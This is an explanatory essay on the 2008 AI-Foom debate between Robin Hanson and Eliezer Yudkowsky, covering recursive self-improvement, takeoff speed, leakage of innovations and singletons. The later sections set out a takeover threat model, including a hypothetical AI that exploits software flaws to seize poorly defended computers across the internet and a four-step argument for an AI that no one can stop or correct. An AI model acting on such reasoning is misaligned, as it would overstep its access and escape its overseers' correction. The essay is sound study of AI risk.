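# The 2008 AI Foom Debate and Its Two Pictures of AI Danger

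## Background: the people, the terms and the shared assumptions

The AI-Foom debate was an exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of it in November and December 2008. They disagreed over whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely enough to plan for, and he feared one enormously capable machine with the wrong goals. Hanson thought it very unlikely. He expected machine minds to arrive in large numbers, as software copies of human brains, and to compete with one another and with people for work. The dangers in such a crowded world are war, races between governments, and wages that barely keep a worker in existence. Hanson predicted the low wages but mostly did not call them a catastrophe. Carl Shulman, a guest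 writer in the debate, did see a catastrophe there, as did some later authors.

### The writers and their posts

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had come to economics from computing, and had been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to a biographical note in the American magazine Reason. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. The guests were Shulman and James Miller, an economist. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, lists Shulman on its title page as a visiting fellow of Yudkowsky's institute.

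The debate began on 23 June 2008, when Yudkowsky, about to leave on a trip, posted what he called a down payment on his views, and Hanson answered the same day. It then lapsed until 12 November, when Hanson posted about an imaginary firm that improves its own tools until it can take over most industries. Posts then followed in quick succession into December.

MIRI collected the posts in an e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Of its 62 chapters, 55 are the debate posts: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, two by Shulman and one by Miller, each with a selection of the authors' comments. The remaining chapters are later or less closely related material, including the transcript of a live debate in June 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. The chapters are not strictly in date order. The June posts appear in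 the middle of the November ones, and Hanson's "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November although it quotes a post of 18 November. The editors also changed some wording. The list of posts in the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* shows that where the e-book has "intelligence explosion" in a title, the original post may have "Singularity".

### The vocabulary

The idea in dispute was already decades old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The mechanism that interested Yudkowsky came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, people could build one with the latent intelligence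 of a baby, and for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected that science would then develop explosively.

Later writers mostly quote one passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular retellings can omit this condition; a Gizmodo article,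 for example, ends the quotation just before it. Good favored building such a machine and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early.

In that passage Good gave no timescale and did not say whether one machine or thousands would do the designing. He also did not consider that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, in which case the explosion could fizzle out. When Hanson treated the idea as Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky credited Good. Hanson replied that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of the literature on economic growth.

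Yudkowsky restated the argument in terms of *optimizers*, processes that reliably hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky's June 2008 post illustrates this with a car. If its parts were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all, let alone as well as the car did. A working car is an extremely improbable arrangement of its parts, but engineers produce such arrangements routinely. Natural selection does something similar with organisms, slowly and without foresight. Using this concept, Yudkowsky could put evolution, human thought and a future AI on one scale and ask what happens when an optimizer works on itself.

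He calls that last case, improving the process that makes the improvements, *recursive self-improvement*. Suppose a programmer asks a capable AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such a method in its own thinking, so if it finds a better one, it can install it and approach the next task with a better mind. Humans have accumulated science for centuries without this kind of improvement, because their brains have stayed much the same.

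*Foom* is a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, driven by its own improvements to itself. By "fast", Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. A foom confined to one project or machine is a *local explosion*. Later writers use the more neutral term *takeoff speed* for how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the 2008 posts, a "hard takeoff" is a very quick one.

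An *emulation* is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Making one would take equipment to scan a brain in great detail, computers powerful enough to run the copy, and software good enough to imitate how brain tissue works. It would not take a theory of intelligence, which is much of the idea's appeal. Hanson first called these copies "bots", and others called them "uploads". In a comment thread Hanson proposed "ems", which Yudkowsky reluctantly accepted. Yudkowsky regarded emulations as modified humans, with ordinary human drives and resentments, and did not count them as AI. The debaters usually use "machine intelligence" to mean both emulations and programmed AI.

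*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose final goals are good for humanity. The usual word today is "aligned".

The last term, *singleton*, is broader than it sounds. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a philosophy journal in 2006), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no one else could thwart it, and so could a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even allows for a singleton with no government in the ordinary sense, if every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values or if one self-enforcing moral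 code spread to everyone. However, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies lay within reach.

A singleton may contain many people and groups who pursue different ends, as a liberal state does. Bostrom held that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, each side has reason to keep building although all would be better off if everyone stopped, and a singleton could make them stop. Bostrom held that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A bad one is worse than a bad state because it has no neighbours that could correct it by overtaking it or taking in its emigrants. He still thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton. The usual contrast is a *multipolar scenario*, a future in which several powers or many AIs coexist and none controls the rest.

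### What both sides accepted

On 18 November 2008, early in the main exchange, Hanson listed the points he thought were common ground. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and people should think about it now. The two feasible routes to it were emulating brains and writing the program directly, which he called hand-coding. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far did not suggest that it would come in the next few decades. Some people should be working on how to make machine minds friendly. Mathematics and deep insights could work better than crude analogy, and long-term historical trends were weak evidence about the future.

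Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed only modestly about whether emulation or hand-coding would succeed first. Trend projections put emulation two to six decades away, and most older AI researchers thought success by hand-coding was many decades off, so Hanson guessed that emulation would come first. Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. Hanson saw a large disagreement over the chance that a single hand-coded program would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the comment printed under the post, Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected the figure Hanson attributed to him.

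They also agreed that growth could become far faster than anything in living memory. Hanson based this on four earlier transitions to a new and much faster kind of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. If the pattern held, another transition was perhaps due. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. An economy that doubles every month grows about four thousand times larger in a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double once.

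Four cases are a thin basis for so exact a forecast, and Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Computer chips had improved steadily through the work of human engineers thinking at human speed, and he argued that progress ought to quicken if minds a million times faster took over. He would not say by how much. He admitted it had never occurred to him that his view should produce numbers until Hanson suggested, at a conference in Oxford, that they check it against past growth rates. Hanson had a growth rate but little explanation of what would cause it. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a self-improving AI should be limited to monthly doublings, so Hanson's forecast of an economy doubling monthly or weekly was the more conservative view.

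### Speed, concentration and goals

The debate involves three separate questions: how quickly AI improves (speed), how far the gains stay with one project, firm or state (concentration), and what the resulting minds are trying to achieve (goals). Agreeing that AI might improve very fast does not settle the other two. The participants often ran the questions together. In his own short statement of his thesis, Yudkowsky predicts a "fast, local increase in capability", which covers both speed and concentration. Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom", by contrast, describes very fast growth in which no one takes over the world.

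A fast change can still be widely shared. Suppose two rival firms are the same size, and one finds a method that doubles its output every four weeks. Eight weeks later the other learns the method, perhaps by hiring an engineer or taking the product apart, and starts doubling just as quickly. At the end of a year the leader has grown 8,192-fold and the follower 2,048-fold. Both have been through a change without parallel in economic history, yet the leader is only four times the size of its rival, as it was when the rival learned the method. If the rival had not learned it all year, the leader would be more than eight thousand times as large.

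The difference lies in *leakage*, the spread of innovations from their maker to others by copying, trade or movement of people. Speed also matters. If output doubles every week, the same eight-week delay gives the leader a 256-fold advantage. In general, a delay of length *L* with a doubling time of *T* produces a lead of 2^(*L*/*T*), so a faster takeoff increases the advantage gained from each week of secrecy. Someone who expects an extremely fast takeoff will therefore tend to expect a concentrated one too, but this depends on an assumption about leakage that needs its own defence. Concentration can also happen without speed. If the world's states merged by treaty over a century, the result could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

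Hanson and Yudkowsky at first used the word "unfriendly" to mean different things. On 16 November Hanson published a list, headed "Friendliness Factors", of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as large differences in resources, and factors that hold it back, such as information leaks. He called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky protested that he had never used the word that way. He used "Friendly" to describe an AI's final values and its behaviour, so he thought a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly Friendly if it did not go about killing people or ordering them around. He said the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence that had used "unfriendly".

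By the time Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person, the subject had narrowed, chiefly to how concentrated control would be. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a discussion page that reproduces Hanson's account, gives the motion as the claim that, compared with first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions, those in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". The audience, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but 20 fewer people voted the second time, so the result is weak evidence of who was right. The motion does identify where the two men disagreed. Yudkowsky had observed in 2008 that most people who rejected foom objected to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

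## 2008: would one project pull ahead, or would gains spread?

Hanson expected the gains from machine intelligence to spread across the world, largely because the gains from farming and industry had done so. He started from a history of growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output that the economist Brad DeLong had pieced together from production and population figures. He found that three distinct modes of exponential growth described two million years of output reasonably well. In June 2008 he presented the idea to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with these figures:

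| Era | Time to double | Number of doublings | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | n/a |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60-fold |

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week to every month assumes another speed-up of 60 to 250 times. But his own figures imply slower growth, since dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives about three months. His oldest figure, for growth in the hunting era, is also uncertain. It relies on two population estimates, about 10,000 early humans at the start of the era and about four million people at the end, and assumes steady growth between them.

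Hanson argued that growth within an era is smooth because no single invention matters very much. Even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complicated device usually improves the whole only a little, and most gains come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, and Hanson could not trace any acceleration in its output between 1950 and 2003 to a particular technology. Growth tends to slow as innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more new ones, which tends to speed it up.

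These totals cover the whole world, so they can't show whether one group or everyone gained. To find out, Hanson needed a case in which a small group tried to outgrow everyone else.

### UberTool, Engelbart and the size of a lead

The November exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to build a set of tools that improve one another. If tool A improves B, B improves C and C improves A, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, provided the circle is short and the effects are strong. Hanson thought that such bursts usually run out, and that at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool would start its burst in private, selling a few minor patents but keeping its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what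 would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have understood a coming technology so well or so early, and Engelbart had a skilled team working on it for years. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at building more tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

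Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users, which a closed team lacks. He did not think Engelbart had missed some vital idea, and he doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. The example is a weaker test of secrecy, because Engelbart showed his work to the public and never tried to take over anything. But it does count against the idea that a team with better tools will necessarily race ahead at improving them.

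Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" list came four days after the UberTool post. Besides unequal resources and leaks, it includes several factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens if each win makes the next one easier, or if the first to reach a valuable resource can easily seize and defend it. It also widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones. It narrows if firms need one another's products or share technical standards. With more competitors, the winner is usually closer to the runner-up but further ahead of the average.

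Hanson saw a trend toward less lopsided results in the historical cases. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to leakage.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list once Hanson had dropped the word "unfriendly", and he added several more. He cared most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He believed that recursivity and the advantage built up from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and could not see why AIs should build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

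### What happens when an optimizer can redesign itself

Yudkowsky's answer depends on separating an optimizer, which he called the meta level, from the things it makes, which he called the object level. Natural selection, for example, produced cats, whose anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that they came from. But cats do not alter that cycle. Only a few products of evolution have altered it, including cells, DNA and sex, and biologists organise the history of life around them.

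Yudkowsky thought human history had the same structure, with discoveries accumulating while the brain stays much the same. In his terms, the meta level has been almost entirely protected from change. Writing and the scientific method changed how people use their brains, but he considered even these minor beside the brain itself, since telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves nothing.

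A self-improving AI would remove the protection, because every part of its design that did any optimizing would be open to redesign, though the laws of physics would still constrain it. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Hanson was wrong to plot output against time, and should plot the optimization that goes into a process against the quality of what comes out. An AI that works on itself puts its improvements back into the work, so its progress over time could look nothing like the past even if the relation between effort and result stayed the same. If the next big invention were a series of drugs, each worth five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double in something like seven years, but he could not believe that the drugs and self-improving AI would both lead to a doubling time of one month.

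Hanson replied the same day and tried to test the theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the meta level matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. The record did not fit this well. Of five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, perhaps two belonged to the second group and none to the first. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and little of what they wrote helped farmers. Scientific thinking had arisen at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once an economy was large and dense enough. He also pointed out that a system able to change its own design might not know how to change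 it usefully.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had read too much into the theory. He said he had not even thought of farming when considering major innovations, and now suggested that it mattered because crop surpluses led to cities, specialists and writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the meta level to cause an acceleration if past accelerations did not line up with such changes.

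In November Yudkowsky answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. A new kind of wolf that used 10% more energy to hunt 20% better might replace the old kind even as the total number of wolves fell. He is right about the wolves, but he offered no other measure that anyone could apply to the historical record. Without one, it is hard to see how historical evidence could count against his theory.

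### Five sources of discontinuity

Yudkowsky then listed five reasons why a mind's abilities might increase suddenly rather than steadily. In a *cascade*, one development makes another possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a *cycle*, a process's output becomes its input in the same way each time, as when an investor reinvests interest. An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. *Recursion* here means redesigning the thing that does the designing.

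The fifth is *magic*, his name for advances that nobody can foresee. Victorians imagined a future with flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly nanotechnology. Such advances are a reason to distrust confident claims about what a smarter mind could not do. But magic is not a mechanism, and it doesn't support any particular speed, because there could be unforeseen obstacles too.

His most detailed example was a nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Each split causes an average of *k* further splits. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With 57 layers in place, the team withdrew a control rod in stages. Each time the radiation rose and then levelled off,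 until the last stage, when *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising.

At a *k* of 0.9994, each split causes on average 0.9994 more, these cause 0.9994² more, and so on. The chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 splits. At a *k* of 1.0006, only about 0.12 per cent higher, the sum has no limit. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes with the radiation doubling every two minutes, and those 14 doublings increased it more than 16,000-fold.

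Yudkowsky used the same letter for self-improvement, where *k* is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. If *k* stays above 1, the process sustains itself. He admitted that the comparison is inexact, because a reactor repeats one reaction, while an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and must keep finding new ones. Its *k* can change as it does so. The speed of the process depends on both *k* and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky noted that in a plutonium accident, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even when *k* is 1.0006.

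Most of the self-improving systems he could point to had a *k* below 1. One example is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to look for more savings. If the savings grow in proportion to its speed, which is unrealistic, its total gain is 24% after the second pass and 24.8% after the third. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so the total approaches a limit of 20%/(1 − 0.2) = 25%.

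A more ambitious example was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It solved problems using rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. By Yudkowsky's definition, EURISKO was more recursive than humans or evolution, but its self-improvement still stalled, even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. EURISKO is therefore evidence for Hanson's point about wisdom, that access to one's own workings does not produce a foom by itself.

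Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in the same way. Hanson had asked whether he thought modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much of the gain went into making still better tools. He said that most of the work of writing or inventing happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse doesn't help. If Engelbart had overestimated by a factor of ten how much effort writers spend on operating the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

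A firm that keeps its tools to itself also gains little from better research if most of the technical progress it uses comes from outside. Suppose it creates 1% of that progress itself. If it becomes 50% better at research, its overall rate of progress rises by only 0.5% (1% of 50%). A firm that did half of the work itself would gain 25%. To pull ahead of the rest of the world, a project has to do most of the work behind its progress itself.

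With this calculation, Yudkowsky conceded much of what Hanson had said about UberTool. The two men could agree that ordinary firms do not outrun the world, because such firms depend on it. They still disagreed about whether a machine could replace the thousands or millions of outside engineers every firm relies on. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to do intellectual work could replace them, and could then improve itself at that work.

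### Flatline or foom

In December Yudkowsky described the effect of recursion mathematically. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, reaching *y* = *mt* after *t* years, where *m* is $10. If the owner reinvests the interest, earnings depend on what has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky proposed similarly replacing *y* = *f*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*) for any process that begins to improve itself.

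He applied it to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to be every 18 months. Suppose the engineers who design the chips are software running on those chips, and each doubling still takes 18 months of their own time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. The series adds up to 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Engineers who merely use computers don't get this effect. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers machines from ten years in the future might shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17.

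Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, and he said that physical limits would prevent anything infinite. But the substitution can itself turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. For example, a process that follows *y* = √*t* slows with time. Substituting gives d*y*/d*t* = √*y*, and one solution is *y* = *t*²/4, which speeds up. Yudkowsky told Hanson in a comment that where returns are less than proportional, the recursive version of a process would be slower than the original. In this example, the recursive version is slower only at first and then overtakes the original. Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of formula, so the formula cannot show that a real AI would accelerate.

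Yudkowsky still concluded from the general argument that a self-improving AI would either stall or foom, because steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right degree of diminishing returns. His evidence that returns do not diminish sharply came from evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the step between them took only a few million years. Hanson thought the factor of four was nowhere near enough to prove the point. He said that if Yudkowsky had found that natural selection does not run into diminishing returns, the result would be worth publishing, but with more analysis.

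Hanson's main reply was a parody of a business plan. In it, a firm studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class the investors lose their million dollars, and in the fast class they make billions, so the firm argues that even a 0.1% chance of the fast class justifies the investment. The argument fails because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models allow it. Hanson added that people take the easiest gains first, which is a basic reason for diminishing returns. Yudkowsky blamed much of the slowdown in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and taxes, which would not apply inside a single mind. But a single mind would also take the easiest gains first, so this does not answer Hanson's point.

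The argument about returns was partly about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts from the study of economic growth, which hundreds of researchers had tested on more familiar events, and he distrusted theories invented for the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that past data usually fit more than one theory. He found that Hanson's own paper on growth with machine workers modelled labour as getting cheaper as computers improved, but did not discuss minds that think faster than people. Hanson replied that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the difference between more workers and faster ones, since nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. Hanson allowed that a model could treat research labour differently, but his established concepts did not yet amount to a tested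 model of the case in dispute.

Yudkowsky also described how an AI might get past a *k* below 1. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the changes it plans. It finds flaws in ordinary software and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough to rent computing power legally. If ten thousand times as much hardware makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement applies to the larger system. Evolution took about five million years to make hominid brains five times larger, while an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the decisive jump when the AI could do research on AI theory as well as its makers, and so take over the last of the work it needed them for.

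### Humans, chimpanzees and leakage

Even if all of this were right, it would show only that progress could be fast. Yudkowsky's best precedent for gains that did not spread was the human species. Chimpanzees got no share of the economy that humans built. In a dialogue set before the rise of humans, an imaginary sceptic wrongly predicts that chimpanzees will profit from this new economy too, because they share 95% of their genes with the human line and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

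Hanson did not dispute the case, but he explained it by the lack of leakage between species. A useful genetic change cannot cross from one species to another, so the innovations in early human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and conversation. Differences in language and culture slow them down, but enough get through to limit the advantage of whoever has them first. For Hanson, the question was what barrier would stop innovations from continuing to spread this way.

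Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. An intelligence explosion would run mainly on rewrites of the software that does the thinking, and a person cannot install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Even if AIs traded improvements with one another, humans could not use them. Hanson replied, in comments the two later reprinted, that this was the key point and that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it clearly. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others, and why an AI without friendly goals would use them to make war rather than to trade. These questions concerned rival AIs, which Yudkowsky's point about human brains did not address.

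Yudkowsky took up the first question at length on 3 December. He began by doubting that there would be a population of specialised AIs with much to trade. He argued that a human skill such as biological research draws on many faculties, so a machine that had it could probably learn other jobs too. An AI limited to that one skill would be as strange as an economy that could make only toasters.

He also argued that the trade itself would be difficult. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it and build other ideas on that concept, so even if they run identical code, they in effect think in different languages. AIs with different designs would have more trouble sharing ideas, and even more trouble exchanging changes to their code. He pointed to the AI research of the time, in which programmers could get databases of examples, but nobody bought ready-made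 knowledge to plug into a new system, and only a few algorithms came into general use.

Finally, he argued that AIs able to understand one another's algorithms and fit them into their own designs would already be able to do AI theory, so the takeoff should have begun before they could trade algorithms.

This last argument matters most, because capable minds or a common design might overcome the difficulties the others describe. Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs built to share, and thought the difficulty of translation was unlikely to stop superintelligences in the long run. The argument from timing also assumes that the first AI able to do the theory would pull away almost at once. If it took years, ideas could leak as researchers read one another's papers and changed employers, even if the AIs could not understand each other. Such leaks would do little to counter a foom that lasted hours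 or weeks, so the case for concentration still depends heavily on the case for speed.

The next day Hanson said he expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those of the farming and industrial eras.

### Content against architecture

Hanson also had reason to expect sharing because he suspected that an AI's abilities would depend less on brilliant design than on a large amount of knowledge. Lenat had reached a similar view, and after EURISKO he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer, mostly by hand. By 2008, according to IEEE Spectrum, Cyc had been under construction for 23 years and held millions of pieces of knowledge. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha held that "Content" was the bottleneck and treated the code as a way to support it.

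If they were right, a foom from redesigning the architecture would be less likely, because the architecture had never held AI back. Knowledge is also easier for others to use. Hanson expected any serious AI project to want to import Cyc's contents and translate them into its own format, since no other source came near Cyc in size and scope. He did not think Cyc was close to success, and said it held too small a share of human common sense to give much hope of human-level AI soon.

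Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random string of characters and seeing what the AI could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would play just as well. Cyc might still count, but he believed that nearly everything else in it would be empty labels. A chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without understanding the fact, and a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He thought Cyc lacked the machinery that turns words into understanding, and that adding more sentences would not supply it.

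Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because anyone who swapped every word for a random one would be unable to hold a conversation too. He added that computers could already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, but he did not claim to know whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good first step towards doing more.

Even if Hanson was right about content, fast growth remained possible. In IEEE Spectrum, he conceded that Cyc might one day know enough to read for itself, learn faster the more it knew, and go through a rapid "knowledge explosion". Nor would projects necessarily share their gains, since one could absorb everything others had published and keep its own additions secret. Its lead would depend on how much it could add by itself, as in Yudkowsky's example of the firm that makes 1% of its own progress.

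In a February 2010 post that the e-book includes with those from 2008, Hanson compared a mind to a city. By his figures, the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised, which nobody understands in any depth. Someone who discovered a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better city, attract the world's population and use the profits to conquer everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because cities work well through thousands of details that people improve a little at a time. Hanson thought that minds were the same, with too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them in one step. The analogy assumes that there is no compact theory of minds to discover. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is some evidence against that assumption, since a few million years of changes to a broadly similar brain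 were enough to let humans build cities.

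## 2008: the danger of a single AI with the wrong goals

A project that outgrew the rest of the world would not necessarily harm anyone. To get from a local explosion to a catastrophe, Yudkowsky needed a further argument about what the winning AI would want and whether anyone could stop it. He never set this argument out in one place. Its parts appear in his December 2008 posts and comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky and in his post of January 2009, *Value is Fragile*. Together they make four steps:

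1. One AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. This needs locality, since gains that spread would lift many AIs and firms together. Speed makes it more likely but is not strictly necessary.
2. Nobody outside can stop or correct the AI. This needs locality too, and enough speed for the AI to get out of reach before others notice and act.
3. The AI's final goals then decide what happens to everyone. Given the first two steps, this needs no more locality or speed, only an AI that keeps its goals.
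4. Most possible goals leave no room for people, or for the things people value. This is a claim about goals alone and needs neither locality nor speed.

If all four hold, the future depends on whether the builders get the goals right before the AI takes off. The claim about goals might also be true of a weak program, but a weak program with bad goals would do little damage.

### Dominance and unfriendliness

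Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" by distinguishing an AI's power from its goals. He thought that an AI in a superior position would be domineering under many possible goals, but not if its final goals weighed heavily against making people unhappy. People could therefore avoid the disaster either by preventing any AI from becoming dominant or by making sure that the dominant AI has good goals.

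On 15 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power. Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave sick people sick when Hanson could have cured them. He also argued that such power takes away the usual excuses for harm, since a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has no need to crush enemies or spy on subjects. Hanson replied that he would take advice and make no sudden moves, and that he could not know what he would decide without careful thought. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem even if the chance of needing an answer was small, but he objected that people who overestimated that chance would neglect other important scenarios. Hanson thus largely accepted that the goals of an all-powerful AI would matter, but doubted that such an AI would exist.

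He also suspected that psychology made the scenario seem more likely than it was. His post "The Bad Guy Bias" quotes a Washington Post article on how people respond to tragedies. Nations devote far more attention and money to deliberate harm than to diseases or accidents that kill many more people, and the psychologist Jonathan Baron had found that people judge harmful acts much more severely than harmful omissions. Hanson inferred that people thinking about the future would worry too much about "evil alien intent" and too little about unintended catastrophe.

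Yudkowsky agreed. People kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI, but he wanted them to think about how well-meaning projects go wrong by default. The bias is a stronger reason to doubt the popular image of a hateful machine than to doubt his argument, in which nobody has to intend any harm. The bias may still make his scenario more gripping than a gradual loss through competition, which has no single culprit.

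### How fast is fast enough?

Hanson thought the scenario required an unbelievable rate of growth. He measured capability by something like economic output. The world has roughly 10¹⁰ people, so an AI able to take it over would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than a person. Hanson put the total growth at more than 10²⁰-fold, or sixty doublings (strictly, about 66), in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that this much growth in a week did not sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end. He imagined some years of work to get the AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement to reach nanotechnology, and more growth after that.

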